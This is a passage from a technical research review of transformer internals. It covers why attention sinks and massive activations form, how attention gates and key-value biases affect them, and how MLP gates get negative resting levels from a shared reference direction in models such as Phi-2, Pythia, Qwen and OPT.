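| current vector | token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| nothing (constant) | channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| nothing (constant) | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
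| nothing (constant) | all heads together | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The constant gates are a useful control because they don't let the model compute anything new. The model already multiplies each head's output by a weight matrix, which can absorb a constant gate. The fall from 3,818 to about 1,900 must therefore come from a change in how training proceeds. Only the gates that read the current vector remove nearly all of the spike. A gate that reads the token's embedding, which identifies the token but contains nothing about its context, works no better than a constant gate.

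These results suggest that massive activations make up for the lack of a way to turn off an attention head's output, rather than the lack of a constant bias. This fits the no-op account of attention sinks. Most of the other experiments are consistent with this, but the key-value bias experiment in LLaMA-1B is not.

| Change | Adds a constant | Adds a switch | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
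| constant v′ in GPT-2 | yes | no | remain |
| constant gate | no | no | remain, at half the size |
| gate on the current vector | no | yes | nearly gone |
| sigmoid weights, not rescaled | no | yes | gone |
| key-value bias in GPT-2 | yes | yes | gone |
| key-value bias in LLaMA-1B | yes | yes | remain |
| empty slot in GPT-2 | no | in part | remain |

Gu and colleagues, who ran the sigmoid experiments, also concluded that sinks act more like key biases, which absorb surplus attention without contributing to the values. *Softpick* (2025) proposes a rectified softmax, whose attention weights also need not sum to one, and reports that it removes both sinks and massive activations.

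Trained gates do seem to be nearly closed much of the time. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that the gate in a Qwen model with a billion parameters let through about 4.5% of the attention output's energy (its squared size) along the directions tested. This corresponds to multiplying the output by about 0.2, whereas a sigmoid gate with an input of zero would multiply it by 0.5 and let 25% of the energy through.

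The lack of an off switch for attention heads is a more convincing explanation for attention sinks than for massive activations. With one gate per token, 31% of heads still had sinks, but the largest activation fell to 316. With a gate that takes the token embedding as input, the same share of heads had sinks, but the largest activation was six times as large. The size of the largest activation therefore depends on more than the number of heads with sinks.

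*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) points out that an empty slot removes the attention sink but leaves massive activations in place. In Kaul and colleagues' models, the slot made the first-token spike several times smaller but did not eliminate it.

One possible explanation is that gates also weaken the gradients that flow back from later tokens to the first token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* derives this effect and finds it in trained models. In Pythia-410M, the largest activation was 17,536 without a gate and 378 with one. If spikes grow in response to those gradients, a gate could suppress them whether or not the head needed a switch. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, weakening the gradients through the value vectors shrank the spikes but left the sinks in place, which supports this possibility.

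### Why spikes can go while sinks stay

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, offers a theory of how attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately. It builds on the idea that sinks prevent over-mixing by drawing attention away from ordinary tokens. However, a token that attends to the sink also takes in the sink's value. On this theory, massive activations solve this problem by limiting mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens.

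Spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B have near-zero value vectors, so other tokens can attend heavily to the sink but receive very little from it, which fits this division of labour.

Under the theory, sinks can survive without spikes if something else keeps the sink's value vector harmless. In the paper's test, completely suppressing massive activations and then removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. A key-value bias has a similar effect because its value vector, v′, contains nothing from any real token. Heads still have a sink, but it is now the extra slot that the bias adds.

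A gate on the value vectors provides a separate check because it can mute the sink's value without being able to switch off the whole head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. By contrast, a gate on the head's output, as described in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, reduced first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Either gate therefore removes the need for a spike, but the output gate also removes much of the need for a sink.

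The ICML paper's claim that gates largely preserve sinks seems too broad. It fits a gate on the values, and perhaps the single gate per token in the 7B study. It does not fit the gates for each head or channel, which left sinks in only about 5% of heads.

Changes to normalisation fit the theory better. When Owen and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh in LLaMA-1B, the largest activation fell to 47. Attention was less concentrated than before, but still concentrated. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) trained a model with a mask that forces heads to have a sink. Its sinks were stronger than usual, and its residual-stream vectors were much shorter. Spikes are evidently just one way that models can learn to support a sink.

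### Ordinary biases in linear layers

None of these experiments tests the b in Wx + b, which is what most people mean by a bias term. GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2 have such biases and still form massive activations. So does Qwen2.5, even though its biases are on the queries, keys and values, where a missing attention bias would be.

One of the GPT-2 experiments, which adds a constant v′ to a head's output, comes closer to testing b than it appears to. Adding v′ is equivalent to adding a value bias. It is also equivalent to adding a bias in the attention block's output layer, since the output matrix turns v′ into another constant. Adding v′ did not remove massive activations, which is evidence that neither bias can replace them.

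In the most direct comparison, Kaul and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models, one with linear biases and one without, and the model with biases had the larger spike.

One reason to expect this result is that a linear bias adds the same vector to every token, while a sink has to differ from the tokens around it. Shifting every key by the same amount doesn't make any token stand out, and without rotary embeddings the softmax cancels the shift altogether. A query bias can favour a distinctive key but can't create one. Biases in the MLP could help produce a massive activation, but they don't provide a separate position for heads to attend to.

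The argument applies to any transformer with softmax attention, but the controlled evidence comes from GPT-2 and may not carry over to other models. The key-value bias, for example, worked in GPT-2 but failed in LLaMA-1B. Training a Llama-style model of at least a billion parameters with and without linear biases would be a much better test.

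## What sets the resting level of MLP gates?

Trained MLP units are off most of the time, as they would be if the MLP's input layer had a negative bias. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that about 3% of the hidden units in T5-Base are active on a typical token, compared with about 50% before training. But T5's MLPs have no bias terms, so something else must keep those units off.

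Tuomi proposes that the threshold comes from the reference direction, the average of the normalised vectors that an MLP receives. Nearly every gate has a small negative weight on this direction, and nearly every token's vector contains it, so this acts much like a negative bias. Most of the evidence comes from Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers that does have a bias term, b, for every gate. In a sample of 400 gates, the median gate was on for 7.6% of tokens, compared with 48% in a copy of the model with random weights.

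### An exact split of the gate's input

Writing a token's normalised vector as r + δ, where r is the reference (b_L in Tuomi's paper, for layer L) and δ averages to zero, splits a gate's pre-activation into

z = w·r + b + w·δ

The first two terms are the gate's operating point, or resting level, and w·r is its coupling to the reference direction. The table gives medians over all gates in four layers of Phi-2, so the rows don't add up exactly.

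| Layer | Coupling w·r | Bias b | Resting level | Gates with coupling larger than bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.535 | −0.027 | −1.568 | 99.98% |
| 10 | −1.226 | −0.022 | −1.250 | 99.99% |
| 14 | −1.091 | −0.021 | −1.115 | 99.96% |
| 22 | −1.130 | −0.018 | −1.149 | 99.94% |

The coupling's typical size is 48 to 56 times that of the bias b. At layer 10, a token's content has to contribute about 1.25 to turn on a typical gate, and deleting b would lower that only to about 1.23.

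The coupling accounts for only 0.5% to 1.4% of the squared length of w, so almost all of w is free to respond to content. In the copy with random weights, couplings are positive as often as negative, so the gates have no common resting level.

The resting level also predicts how often each gate is on, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Tuomi points out that this is close to a tautology, because the resting level is the gate's average pre-activation, and a value with a higher average will usually be above zero more often. When Tuomi shuffled the resting levels among the gates, so that each gate kept its own variation around another gate's average, the correlation was still 0.87 to 0.93. Adding resting levels from the trained model to the random copy gave a correlation of 0.98.

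Tuomi puts more weight on a comparison in which random directions of the same length replace r, and the correlation drops to between 0.06 and 0.09. But only the true average can give a gate's average pre-activation, so a random direction was likely to do badly. The length of w alone orders the gates almost as well as r does (−0.88 to −0.90).

The remaining static evidence is the sign and size of the coupling, which only show where the constant is. Experiments that change the reference direction are needed to test whether the model depends on it.

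### How steady is the reference?

The coupling can replace b only if the reference contributes about the same amount to every token. Tuomi computed r separately on two halves of the text, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99. The similarity was about as high on prose that wasn't used in the average, but only 0.76 to 0.84 on code. Thresholds that depend on r can therefore shift between prose and code.

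The growth of residual vectors with depth doesn't upset the thresholds either. In Phi-2, the average length of a token's residual vector grows from 26 at layer 2 to 132 at layer 28. The average vector grows at about the same rate, so its length stays at 33% to 44% of that average length. LayerNorm then divides out the growth, and the length of r stays between 6.6 and 10.1. In the random copy, the average vector's share climbs steadily from 54% to 78%, so the stable share in Phi-2 is a result of training.

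The component along r still varies somewhat from token to token. At layer 8, it averages about 6.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.8, or 12% of the mean. A threshold of 1.25 would therefore vary by about 0.15, so the coupling approximates a stored bias well but not perfectly.

This variation stays small mainly because of LayerNorm. If LayerNorm's divisor stayed at its average value instead of adapting to each token, the variance at layer 8 would rise from 0.62 to 4.25. The rest of the reduction comes from averaging, because the component is a sum of contributions from many blocks. The token embeddings contribute almost nothing to the component. Up to layer 27, the average output of every attention block and every MLP points partly along the reference. The first layer's blocks contribute the most, 28% of the component at layer 8.

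### Removing the direction, or swapping it for another

Tuomi's main experiment changes how much of the reference a token's vector contains and counts how many gates fire strongly, with an output above 0.5. In unmodified Phi-2, about 1% of gate outputs at layer 10 exceed 0.5. The experiment edits the residual stream before normalisation, along the direction of the stream's average. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.83 with r in layers 6 to 18. The table gives the results at layer 10. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions move.

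| Change at layer 10 of Phi-2 | Change in strong firing, percentage points | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| reference removed | +8.6 | 0.52 |
| reference halved | +2.3 | 0.04 |
| reference increased by half | −0.7 | 0.02 |
| reference doubled | −0.9 | 0.06 |
| same amount removed along a random direction | +0.2 | 0.02 |
| reference moved to a random direction | +7.8 | 0.48 |
| reference moved to a shuffled copy of itself | +8.4 | 0.95 |
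| reference moved to layer 18's average direction | +0.3 | 0.004 |

Removing the reference multiplies strong firing by about nine, and doubling the reference eliminates most of the original strong firing. Strong firing also rises with removal and falls with doubling at layers 6 and 14. Across the three layers, removing the reference has 23 to 59 times the effect of removing the same amount along a random direction. These changes hardly affect firing in the random copy.

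Removing the component also shortens the vector, so LayerNorm makes what remains a little larger, which alone might turn gates on. This effect should be small, because removing a component with a third of the vector's length enlarges the rest by only about 6%. The rows in which the component moves to another direction rule out this explanation more directly, because the vector keeps roughly its original length. Moving the component to a random direction turns gates on almost as much as removing it. Moving it to the average direction of layer 18, which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with that of layer 10, changes almost nothing. The gates evidently respond to the component's direction and not just to the size of the vector.

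A threshold should also work less well if its constant fluctuates, even if the average stays the same. Tuomi added random noise with a mean near zero along r, and this changed predictions 8 to 42 times as much as equally strong noise along a random direction. This result supports the bias reading more directly than removal does, because it shows that the model depends on the constant being steady as well as present.

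When the reference is removed at one layer, later blocks gradually rebuild it. After Tuomi removed it at layer 6, it was back to normal by layers 26 to 30, so a single removal understates how much the model depends on it. Removing the reference at all the measured layers from layer 6 on raised the prediction loss by 4.75 nats, which means the correct next token became about 116 times less likely on average. The KL divergence was 4.38, compared with 0.65 for the same intervention in the random copy. When removal started at layer 14 instead, the KL divergence fell to 0.55, so the dependence is strongest in the earlier part of this range.

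A single removal mostly hurts predictions that were already uncertain. In a test on only 16 sentences, removal at layer 16 raised the loss by 0.94 nats where the next-token prediction was uncertain and by 0.04 where it was fairly certain. Tuomi ran the swaps only at layer 10 of Phi-2, and ran the removal at many layers only in that model.

### A prompt that divides the reference out

Removing a direction by hand, like zeroing massive activations, may put the model in a state that no text would produce. Tuomi therefore looked for a real prompt with the same effect and found that a single token repeated many times has it. On such a prompt, the divisor in Phi-2's LayerNorm is 8 to 15 times its usual size. The component along the reference falls from 6.8 to 0.9 at layer 8 and from 7.1 to 1.0 at layer 24, where gates are on 79% of the time instead of 9%.

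The divisor is probably large because repeated tokens acquire massive activations, as the first token does. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this in LLaMA2-7B to the few MLP units that enlarge the first token's vector. Disabling these units shrank the repeated tokens' vectors. The team found similar behaviour in other LLaMA models and in Mistral, but did not study Phi-2.

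The repeated token doesn't isolate the reference as cleanly as Tuomi's edits do. If the larger divisor only shrank the reference and the content, z would be near zero and about half of the gates should be on. Instead, 79% are on, so the enlarged part of the repeated token's vector also seems to push many gates up.

Ordinary text is far from this state. Repeating the first two tokens of a document raises the divisor to 2.7, compared with 0.99 for prose, but repeating the first four gives 0.92. When normal text follows a repetitive passage, most of the excess firing disappears within two or three tokens.

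### Other models, and the exception of OPT

Tuomi computed the same split in several other models. The coupling is negative in all of those shown in the table, but its size varies widely.

| Model | Typical resting level | Coupling compared with gate bias |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −1.57 to −1.12 | 48 to 56 times |
| GPT-2-medium | −1.52 to −0.99 | 15 to 18 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | −1.08 to −0.74 | 38 to 43 times |
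| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.14 to −0.37 | no gate bias |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.21 to −0.07 | no gate bias |

The removal experiment also worked in two of these models. Removing the reference at one layer raised the share of time gates were on by 32 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and 30 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and doubling it lowered the share by 12 and 8 points, respectively. Removal along a random direction had almost no effect. Qwen is the most useful case because its gates have no b, so their resting level can come only from the coupling.

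TinyLlama's resting level is so close to zero that "off by default" describes it poorly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that SiLU leaves a weakly negative gate slightly negative instead of switching it off. It turns −0.2 into about −0.09, so the unit writes a small output with the opposite sign from the one a positive gate would give. The coupling in TinyLlama therefore shifts the gates without closing them.

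Larger Llama models seem to behave similarly. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the activation functions of Falcon-7B and Llama-7B with ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, and then trained the models a little further. Afterward, 94% of hidden values were zero in Falcon-7B, but only 62% were in Llama-7B. The paper then used ReLU(z − 1) in Llama, which amounts to an explicit bias of −1 on every gate. Far more gates stayed off, and accuracy was about the same as with plain ReLU. Llama can apparently work with a higher threshold than it learned, at least after some retraining.

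OPT is the exception among the models Tuomi examined. In opt-350m and opt-1.3b, the resting level is 40 to 130 times weaker than in the other models, and b supplies most of what is left. To find out why, Tuomi separated the LayerNorm shift β from the rest of the reference:

w·r = w·(r − β) + w·β

In OPT, the terms from the residual stream and β are each about 0.5 to 0.6 in size and have opposite signs. On its own, the residual stream would lower the gates about as much as in GPT-2, but β raises them again, leaving a coupling of only about 0.006. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, β mostly adds to the coupling.

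This finding is hard to reconcile with how seldom OPT's hidden units are active. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 96% of the hidden values in OPT-1.3B are zero. A resting level near zero allows this only if the pre-activations are very lopsided, for instance if a unit sits at −0.1 for 96% of tokens and jumps to 2.4 for the rest. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that more than 70% of the units in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model never activate. The pre-activation of such a unit is never above zero, so its average can't be either. That average could still be very close to zero, but OPT's resting levels are worth measuring again.

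Tuomi reports a rank correlation of exactly 0.000 between resting level and firing in OPT, and attributes it to the small resting level. That explanation is incomplete because a rank correlation depends on the order of the values, not their size.

Tuomi also notes that OPT is the only family in the sample that uses ReLU, so either ReLU or the gate bias could be the cause. T5 is evidence against ReLU. It uses ReLU and has no gate bias, but its units are still off about 97% of the time, which would be difficult without a negative coupling.

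### How much of the reference is itself a stored bias?

The comparison between w·r and b leaves out the explicit biases elsewhere in the model. The LayerNorm shift β and the output biases of earlier attention blocks and MLPs all contribute to r. Tuomi calculated what share of the reference comes from such parameters:

- **Pythia-410M:** 52% to 84%, depending on the layer
- **Phi-2:** 41% to 47%
- **Pythia-1.4B:** 26% to 40%
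- **GPT-2-medium:** 10% to 32%
- **Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama and SmolLM2:** 0%

In opt-350m the share is negative, because the stored constants work against the reference.

The resting level in Phi-2 is only partly an implicit bias, because most gates depend on explicit biases elsewhere in the model, though hardly on b_in. If gates respond to the stored part of the reference as they do to the rest, these other biases supply roughly 0.5 of a typical coupling of 1.23 at layer 10, more than 20 times what the gate's own b contributes.

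The figure of exactly zero for Qwen2.5 needs correcting because the model has value biases. These add a constant to every token's attention output, so some of the model's reference may come from parameters. TinyLlama follows the Llama design and has no such biases, so it is the clearer example of a model that has to compute its whole reference.

### What other researchers have found

Tuomi is the paper's only author, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments. The code and data are public, so a replication should not be difficult. Two other teams have studied parts of the mechanism for different reasons.

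Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3 design and found a strong shared direction in it, which they report in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, a paper on training models with 4-bit numbers. Late in training, nearly every token's vector at the input of a deep MLP had a positive cosine similarity with the average vector, and the average generally grew relative to the rest as training went on. This confirms that a shared component exists in another model family, but the team did not test how it affects the gates.

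Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same arithmetic at work in a different kind of network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break a model's activations into interpretable features. Before training, each feature's pre-activation splits into w·μ, where μ is the average activation, and a part that varies with the input. If w·μ is negative enough, no input can switch the feature on. The team derived the share of features that are dead for this reason from the start:

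share dead = Φ(−4.26 / γ), with γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension and the constant 4.26 applies to a test on 100,000 samples. At γ = 1 almost no features are dead. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, the share is about 39%. Competition between features can kill many more. Subtracting the average from the input reduced the total for AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

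The autoencoder's bias could learn to cancel μ, but this takes a long time. In tests with artificial data and a high γ, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million training steps. In the language models tested, γ was low enough for autoencoders to train without dead features. Simon and colleagues show that a constant input can determine which units ever switch on, and that a bias parameter may be slow to correct this. They don't show that a language model's own gates get their thresholds this way.

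### Why does the gate's own bias stay near zero?

In the saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, Tuomi found no early phase in which training sets the thresholds through b before moving them into the coupling. The gate biases start at zero, and their typical size never exceeds 0.04. The coupling grows from 0.16 at step 512 to 0.38 at step 1,000 and reaches 0.84 to 0.95 by step 4,000. At every checkpoint after the start, the coupling is larger than the bias in at least 99.6% of gates.

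Tuomi also trained a model with 160 million parameters, saving it more often early in training. By about step 800, the median gate had gone from being on half of the time to 7.5% of the time. Induction heads, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text, developed later, between steps 3,000 and 12,000. In a second version with attention disabled, the model could predict each token only from the one before it. Its gates still settled at 7.7%, compared with 6.7% for a matching model with attention. The resting level can therefore form without information from other tokens, although each result comes from a single training run.

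Research on why hidden units become inactive may explain the gates' resting level. At the start of training, the weights that follow a hidden unit are random, so an active unit mostly adds noise to the output. Li and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, gradient descent therefore lowers positive activations on average. In their experiments, most units became inactive even when the labels or images were random.

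Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, extended the proof to every layer of a ReLU network, though again only for the start of training. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters, they found that 89% of pre-activations were negative with either ReLU or GELU. The exception in their experiments was an image network with batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's average just before the activation function; about 44% of that network's pre-activations were negative.

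This account could be a rival to Tuomi's if it made the reference unnecessary, but the two fit together. One explains why training lowers the gates, and the other explains which weights do the lowering. Together they also suggest why b stays so small. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a gate's pre-activation z, and ḡ its average over tokens. In one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the two parts of the resting level change by

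change in b = −η ḡ

change in w·r = −η ḡ ‖r‖²

if g varies independently of the input and r stays fixed during the step. Shvetsov and colleagues measured how g and the input vary together in two image networks and found the effect to be very small.

With the length of r between 6.6 and 10.1, the coupling would move 44 to 102 times as fast as the bias. The measured ratio in Phi-2 is 48 to 56. The match is probably partly luck, because r changes during training and Adam evens out the step sizes of different parameters. But the coupling should still move faster than the bias under Adam, since small changes to 2,560 weights add up along r while b is a single number.

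On this explanation, b stays near zero because the coupling reaches the required threshold first, which doesn't imply that a computed constant works better than a stored one. Training a model with the average subtracted from each MLP's input would test the explanation. The coupling would then have nothing to act on, so b should grow if the gates still need a threshold.

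## Are massive activations what sets that resting level?

An MLP gate's pre-activation is computed from only the current token's vector, so a massive activation of 2,600 at the first token is not an input to the gate at any later token. Gates in Phi-2 rest at about −1.2 on text in general, and a massive activation at the first token can't directly set that level.

A massive activation barely changes the average either. After normalisation, the largest coordinate of a spike token in LLaMA2-7B is about 55. In a text of 4,096 tokens with one spike token, this adds 55 / 4,096 ≈ 0.013 to that coordinate of the reference direction. Even that would change only a gate's average pre-activation, not its pre-activation at ordinary tokens.

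A gate's threshold has to come from something that ordinary tokens share, which could include their values in the dimension that spikes. Suppose dimension k equals 1,000 at the first token and 3 at every other token, and normalisation leaves the 3 unchanged. A gate with a weight of −0.4 on this dimension gets −1.2 from it at every ordinary token. Setting the 1,000 to zero wouldn't change the gate's input at those tokens unless attention passed the change on to them, so the dimension can set thresholds even if the massive activation in it does not.

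A constant doesn't need to be large to work as a bias. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model without bias terms in its linear layers. The model often reasons in loops until it runs out of tokens, so Syed trained only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients to make it finish its answers. Of these weights, 64% belonged to four channels through which the first three attention layers write to the residual stream. The steadiest channel had a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07, a ratio of about 40 in magnitude. The same ratio is about 18 for the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, although that measures variation between texts.

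If channel c stays close to its mean μ_c, changing its outgoing weights by Δ_c adds almost the same vector, μ_c Δ_c, at every token. Syed trained an edit to these four channels alone, then replaced it with three fixed vectors added to the original model. Accuracy on 96 maths problems was 45.8% with the fixed vectors, 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% with the original model. Training can evidently build a bias from values between 2 and 3, if they are steady. But Syed did not examine MLP gates.

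### How close is the reference to the spike in Phi-2?

In Phi-2, the reference's cosine similarity is at most 0.17 with the first token's direction and at most 0.27 with the massive dimensions or the sink direction that Tuomi tested. Squared, these similarities mean that the directions account for at most 3% and 7% of the reference's squared length. Two random directions in Phi-2's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so there is some overlap, but not much.

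The overlap with the sink direction also grows with depth, from 0.12 at layer 6 to 0.27 at layer 18. The resting level is lowest at layer 6 (−1.57, compared with about −1.1 at layers 14 and 22), where the overlap is smallest.

In the copy of Phi-2 with random weights, by contrast, the reference and the sink direction are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99. Leaving the first 16 positions out of the average is therefore not enough to separate them, so the separation in the trained model must come from training.

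A small cosine doesn't strictly rule out a large effect, because the threshold also depends on the gate's weights. If the reference has a length of 8, its component along a direction whose cosine with it is 0.27 has a length of about 2.2. To get −1.2 from that component alone, a gate would need a weight of −0.55 along that direction, nearly four times its typical weight on the reference itself. A few gates might have such weights, but it is hard to see why almost all would.

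Better evidence comes from the timing, since gates in layers 6 to 14 already have strongly negative resting levels and the spike emerges at layer 21. Owen and colleagues saw Phi-2's massive activations build up gradually, so smaller versions of the spike may exist in earlier layers, but the gates rest well below zero long before it reaches full size.

Ordinary cosines can mislead when a few dimensions vary much more than the rest. Tuomi therefore repeated the comparison with a covariance-weighted version:

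cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normalised MLP inputs. This is the correlation, across tokens, between a vector's components along a and b. Between the reference and the spike or sink directions it came out at −0.23 to +0.01. Random pairs had a median of 0.03, and the reference and the raw stream's average, which should agree, scored 0.91 to 0.95.

This addresses the objection about unequal variances, but it provides little evidence about thresholds, because a correlation measures how two components vary together, while a resting level depends on their averages. Two components could both be large and constant and have no correlation.

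The reference overlaps more with outlier dimensions than with the spike. The twenty largest outlier dimensions of Phi-2's last layer account for 10% to 23% of the reference's squared length, compared with 0.8% if it were spread evenly across all dimensions. But only about two to five of the reference's own twenty largest coordinates are among those twenty dimensions.

### Freezing the coordinates or removing the direction

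Tuomi also compared the effects on Phi-2's predictions at layer 16, using 16 sentences.

| Change at layer 16 | Increase in loss (nats) | Top prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| massive dimensions fixed at their averages | 0.086 | 87% |
| reference direction removed | 0.493 | 70% |

The two edits aren't comparable, so their results don't show that the reference is almost six times as important as the massive dimensions. Fixing dimensions at their averages preserves any constant offset, while removing the reference deletes it. Even if the massive dimensions supplied the entire resting level, fixing them would leave the average gate unchanged. The 0.086 nats therefore measure how much the model uses the variation in these dimensions, not how much it uses their constant part.

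A fair comparison would set the massive dimensions to zero at ordinary tokens. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations is harmless in Phi-2, but they did not make this comparison, since they changed only the few extreme values.

Both edits do most of their damage at uncertain predictions and at function words such as "the" and "of". Removing the reference raised the loss by 0.88 nats at function words and by 0.36 at content words. This could mean that the massive dimensions and the reference have related functions, or that any edit easily disturbs uncertain predictions.

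### Where the dimensions coincide

In the SwiGLU models studied in Tuomi's companion paper, *The carried reference tunes a switch–multiplier continuum in gated (GLU) MLPs* (2026), the reference's largest coordinates are the massive dimensions, unlike in Phi-2.

That paper also describes how the coupling to the reference affects a SwiGLU unit, which multiplies SiLU(z) by a second number computed from the same input. At a resting level of −4, small changes in z hardly affect SiLU's output, so the unit acts like a switch that stays off until its input is strong enough. At −0.1, SiLU's slope is about 0.45, and the unit acts more like a multiplier of z and the second number. Typical gates in some layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B are near the switch end of this range, while TinyLlama's are near the multiplier end. If the massive dimensions supply much of the reference in such a model, they also help determine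 whether a unit acts more like a switch or a multiplier.

Cao and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from their Qwen3-style model. They took the largest 0.1% of the entries in a layer's activations and asked how much of each one came from the average of its column, that is, from the mean of that dimension over all tokens:

mean share of entry (i, j) = mⱼ² / Xᵢⱼ²

where Xᵢⱼ is dimension j of token i and mⱼ is the column's average. Early in training, most of these outliers came from variation between tokens. Late in training, the median share in deep layers was about 95%. A typical outlier was then almost entirely something that nearly all tokens had in common.

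A shift in the average can produce many more extreme values than one might expect. If a column varies around its average m as a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the chance that an entry exceeds t in magnitude is

P(|X| > t) = Q((t − |m|) / τ) + Q((t + |m|) / τ)

where Q(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. With τ = 1 and t = 5, an average of 3 gives a probability of 2.3%, about 40,000 times as high as an average of 0.

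Cao and colleagues used this finding to build a method that subtracts the average, handles it separately, and rounds what remains to 4-bit numbers. This reduced the loss gap to 16-bit training from 2.70% to 1.19%. Subtracting an average would hardly help if the outliers were a few isolated spikes.

For the same reason, these outliers are mostly not massive activations in Sun and colleagues' sense. The model's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the top 0.1% is about one entry per token, and a few spikes per text would barely affect the median. A column that is enormous at one token out of 4,096 and near zero at the others has an average of 1/4,096 of the spike, which gives a mean share of about 0.00000006. A share of 95% is possible only if the column is large at most tokens. Cao and colleagues' result is therefore about outlier dimensions, some of which may also be massive dimensions, as dimension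 1423 is in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The same dimensions might hold both the spike and the shared average because the weights that create the spike also leave a small offset on all the other tokens, though this is a conjecture. The block that creates the spike adds roughly λₖ(s·x)² to dimension k, where s is the trigger direction. A square is never negative, so this pushes dimension k the same way at every token. Ordinary tokens have weaker inputs, for which SiLU(z) is about z/2, so they would get about half of what the formula gives. With λₖ = 1, 4,096 dimensions and a cosine similarity of 0.02 to s, an ordinary token would get an offset of about 0.8, well above LLaMA2-7B's median magnitude of 0.2. The offset would vary with each token's similarity to s, so it might not be steady enough to set a threshold.

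Shi and colleagues use wording similar to Tuomi's for a different object. They write that a massive activation can serve as a "stable and shared global reference vector", meaning that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B stays nearly the same across texts and layers. They are interested in its effect on attention. Tuomi's reference is shared between the tokens within a text.

### Can attention carry the constant to later tokens?

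A spike can affect the gates of later tokens only through attention, which adds the offset aᵢ v_s (the spike token's value vector times its share of the attention). These value vectors tend to be small, but the offset may still matter because steady contributions add up faster than fluctuating ones. A hundred contributions of 0.01 in the same direction sum to 1, which is about as large as the typical sum of a hundred independent fluctuations of size 0.1.

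Attention does supply a partly constant output along the reference. At layer 10 of Phi-2, Tuomi split the attention and MLP outputs each into a part along the reference and the rest, and calculated how much of each part's mean square came from its average. For attention, the average accounted for 45% of the mean square along the reference and 1.4% elsewhere. For the MLP, it accounted for 0.3% in both parts.

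Massive activations are an unlikely source of this pattern, although the indirect route would produce it, because Phi-2's spike emerges eleven layers later. The value and output biases in Phi-2's attention blocks are another possible source. A head could also provide a constant without biases or sinks. If it spreads its attention over hundreds of ordinary tokens, its output is close to their average value vector, which changes little from one position to the next. This averaging can make the constant share as high as 96% along the reference and 86% elsewhere, as it does in the copy with random weights, which has no massive activations and whose biases are all zero.

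In the Qwen3-style model, the MLPs seem to contribute more to the shared average than attention does. Cao and colleagues found that late in training, the average grew mainly along the MLP path, while attention mostly changed the average's direction. They also found a clear shared average in the first layer after only 10,000 training steps. Spikes usually form a few layers later, so the first-layer average probably does not depend on them.

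Tuomi's small model without attention is the strongest evidence that the indirect route isn't required. Its typical resting level was still 1.3 standard deviations below zero, compared with 1.5 in the matching model with attention. Both models have explicit biases outside their gates, so this doesn't show that a bias-free model could do the same.

Syed's bias-free model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has constant channels in its first three layers, which use linear attention. A constant had therefore formed at every token before the first softmax layer, where an ordinary attention sink could appear. It is unknown whether this constant reaches the gates.

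Spikes could still contribute to the resting level in a fully trained model. Tuomi's edits removed the reference at layer 6 but left the first 16 positions untouched, so some of its recovery may have come through attention to those positions.

### How to decide it in a bias-free model

In Phi-2, massive activations do not set the resting level, at least in the layers before the spike. In SwiGLU models whose reference lies mostly in the massive dimensions, the values of those dimensions at ordinary tokens may well account for much of the resting level. It is not yet known how much the spike adds through attention in these models.

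Qwen3-4B would be a good model for testing this. Unlike Qwen2.5, it has no query, key or value biases. Shi and colleagues found that its spike emerges at layer 7, only on the first token, so the gates in earlier layers provide a comparison within the same model. If those gates already rest well below zero, the spike isn't necessary for a negative resting level.

For later layers, one can split the coupling exactly:

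w·r = Σₖ wₖ rₖ (k in M) + Σₖ wₖ rₖ (k not in M)

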